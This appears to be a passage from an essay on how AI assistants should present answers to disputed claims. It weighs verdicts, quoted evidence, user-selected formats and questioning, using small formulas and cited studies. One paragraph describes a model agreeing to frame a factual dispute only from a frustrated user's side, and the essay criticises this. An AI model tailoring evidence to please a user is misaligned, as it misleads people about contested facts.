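With *u* at 73%, as in DeepMind's evidence group, the cut-off is 63% if the burden of reading equals a tenth of the value of a right answer, and 72% if it equals a hundredth. Questions about medicines and football scores therefore need different cut-offs. The formula assumes that the user judges easy and hard claims equally well, which is unlikely.

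If an assistant switches from verdicts to quotations when it is unsure, users who are used to verdicts will soon work out what the change means. They will be right, but knowing this affects how they read the quotations, so they no longer judge the evidence without the AI's influence. They will also take a plain verdict as a sign that the assistant is sure, which makes its confident mistakes more convincing. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, highlighting uncertain words may have made mistakes in the unmarked words more convincing. An assistant can reduce the problem by using the same layout for every answer and stating any doubt in the first line.

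The rule is ambiguous for the origin of Covid-19, because an assistant can be almost certain that the question is open while being unsure which origin is right. The developer has to decide which kind of confidence the rule refers to. Under the first, the assistant would say firmly that the question is not settled, and under the second, it would show the evidence without giving a verdict.

### A format chosen by the user

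Users know how much time they have and what they need the answer for, which is a reason to let them choose between a verdict and the evidence. A setting takes almost no effort once they have chosen it, whereas asking "Verdict or evidence?" before every answer would quickly become tiresome. OpenAI already lets users change much of how its models present an answer.

However, people may not choose what helps them. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study rated one-sided reasons helpful more often than reasons both for and against. In Warren and colleagues' survey, more than 95% of users were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an AI's accuracy, so many may choose bare verdicts because they believe they would spot a mistake. In the previous 30 days, 81% had seen inaccurate information from a chatbot, but that figure includes only the errors they noticed.

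Choosing a format is also different from choosing a side. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frustrated user doesn't want to hear about both sides, and the model agrees to frame things from the user's perspective from then on. That may be harmless in a discussion of taste, but in a dispute about Covid-19 it would give each friend a different selection of the evidence. A safer setting would let users choose an answer's length and order while keeping its conclusion, its stated doubt and the strongest opposing fact.

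User choice can't replace a default completely either, since new users need an answer before they have chosen anything.

### Questions for people who want to learn

A student practising source-checking or a volunteer who moderates a local forum may gladly spend ten minutes on one poster. The windmill is a good exercise for them, because looking for the missing part of a quotation will help with other posters. They can learn a more general skill from the Covid-19 questions by asking what each explanation predicts. The assistant should warn them at the start that they won't reach a verdict on the origin.

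Recognising who wants to learn is difficult. OpenAI asks its models to assume that users' long-term goals include learning and truth-seeking. That doesn't give an assistant permission to question everyone, because OpenAI also warns that trivial questions waste people's time and generally wants a model to attempt an answer before asking for more information. A user who says "Help me work out whether this is true" is inviting questions, unlike one who asks "Which of us is right?" When the wording is unclear, the assistant can answer and then offer practice.

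This default can also fail the people it is meant to help. If the assistant is wrong, its questions can lead them to the same mistake. There is also little evidence, from experiments that tested people later, that a short Socratic conversation makes them better at judging new claims.

### One user today and a population over years

A default that gives each user the most accurate answer today might leave people less able to judge claims without it. How much this matters depends on how many claims they still judge alone. Let *f* be the share of doubtful claims that people take to an assistant. Suppose a demanding default, such as questions first, lowers accuracy on those claims by *d* points but raises accuracy on all the others by *g* points. People then judge more claims correctly overall if

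(1 − *f*)*g* > *fd*, which means *g* > *fd* / (1 − *f*)

If people ask about one doubtful claim in ten and the demanding default lowers their score on it by five points, a gain of just over half a point on each of the other nine makes up for the loss. If they ask about half of all doubtful claims, they need to gain more than five points on each of the rest to come out ahead. The case for teaching weakens as people consult assistants more often, unless they also need the skill to judge the assistants.

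No experiment so far could have detected a gain of half a point, so the evidence doesn't show that a demanding default is useless. But imposing one on people who asked for something else is hard to justify, because it would definitely take more of their time for a benefit that nobody has measured.

Developers also differ on whether an assistant should weigh society's interests in this way. Anthropic wants Claude to consider how it affects the way people reason as a group. OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal and doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. On OpenAI's view, a model shouldn't decide for itself to withhold an answer for the public good, though the company could still choose a default with the public in mind.

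Given what is known now, the best single default is a verdict with quoted evidence. It works reasonably well both for hurried users, who get an answer, and for the population, which the evidence can help even if most people ignore it. Suppose 100,000 people receive the same wrong answer, 1% of them read the quoted passage, and half of those notice that it doesn't support the verdict. Then 500 people know about the error, nearly all of whom would have missed it with a bare verdict. The other 99,500 benefit only if those 500 can report the mistake easily and the developer corrects the answer.
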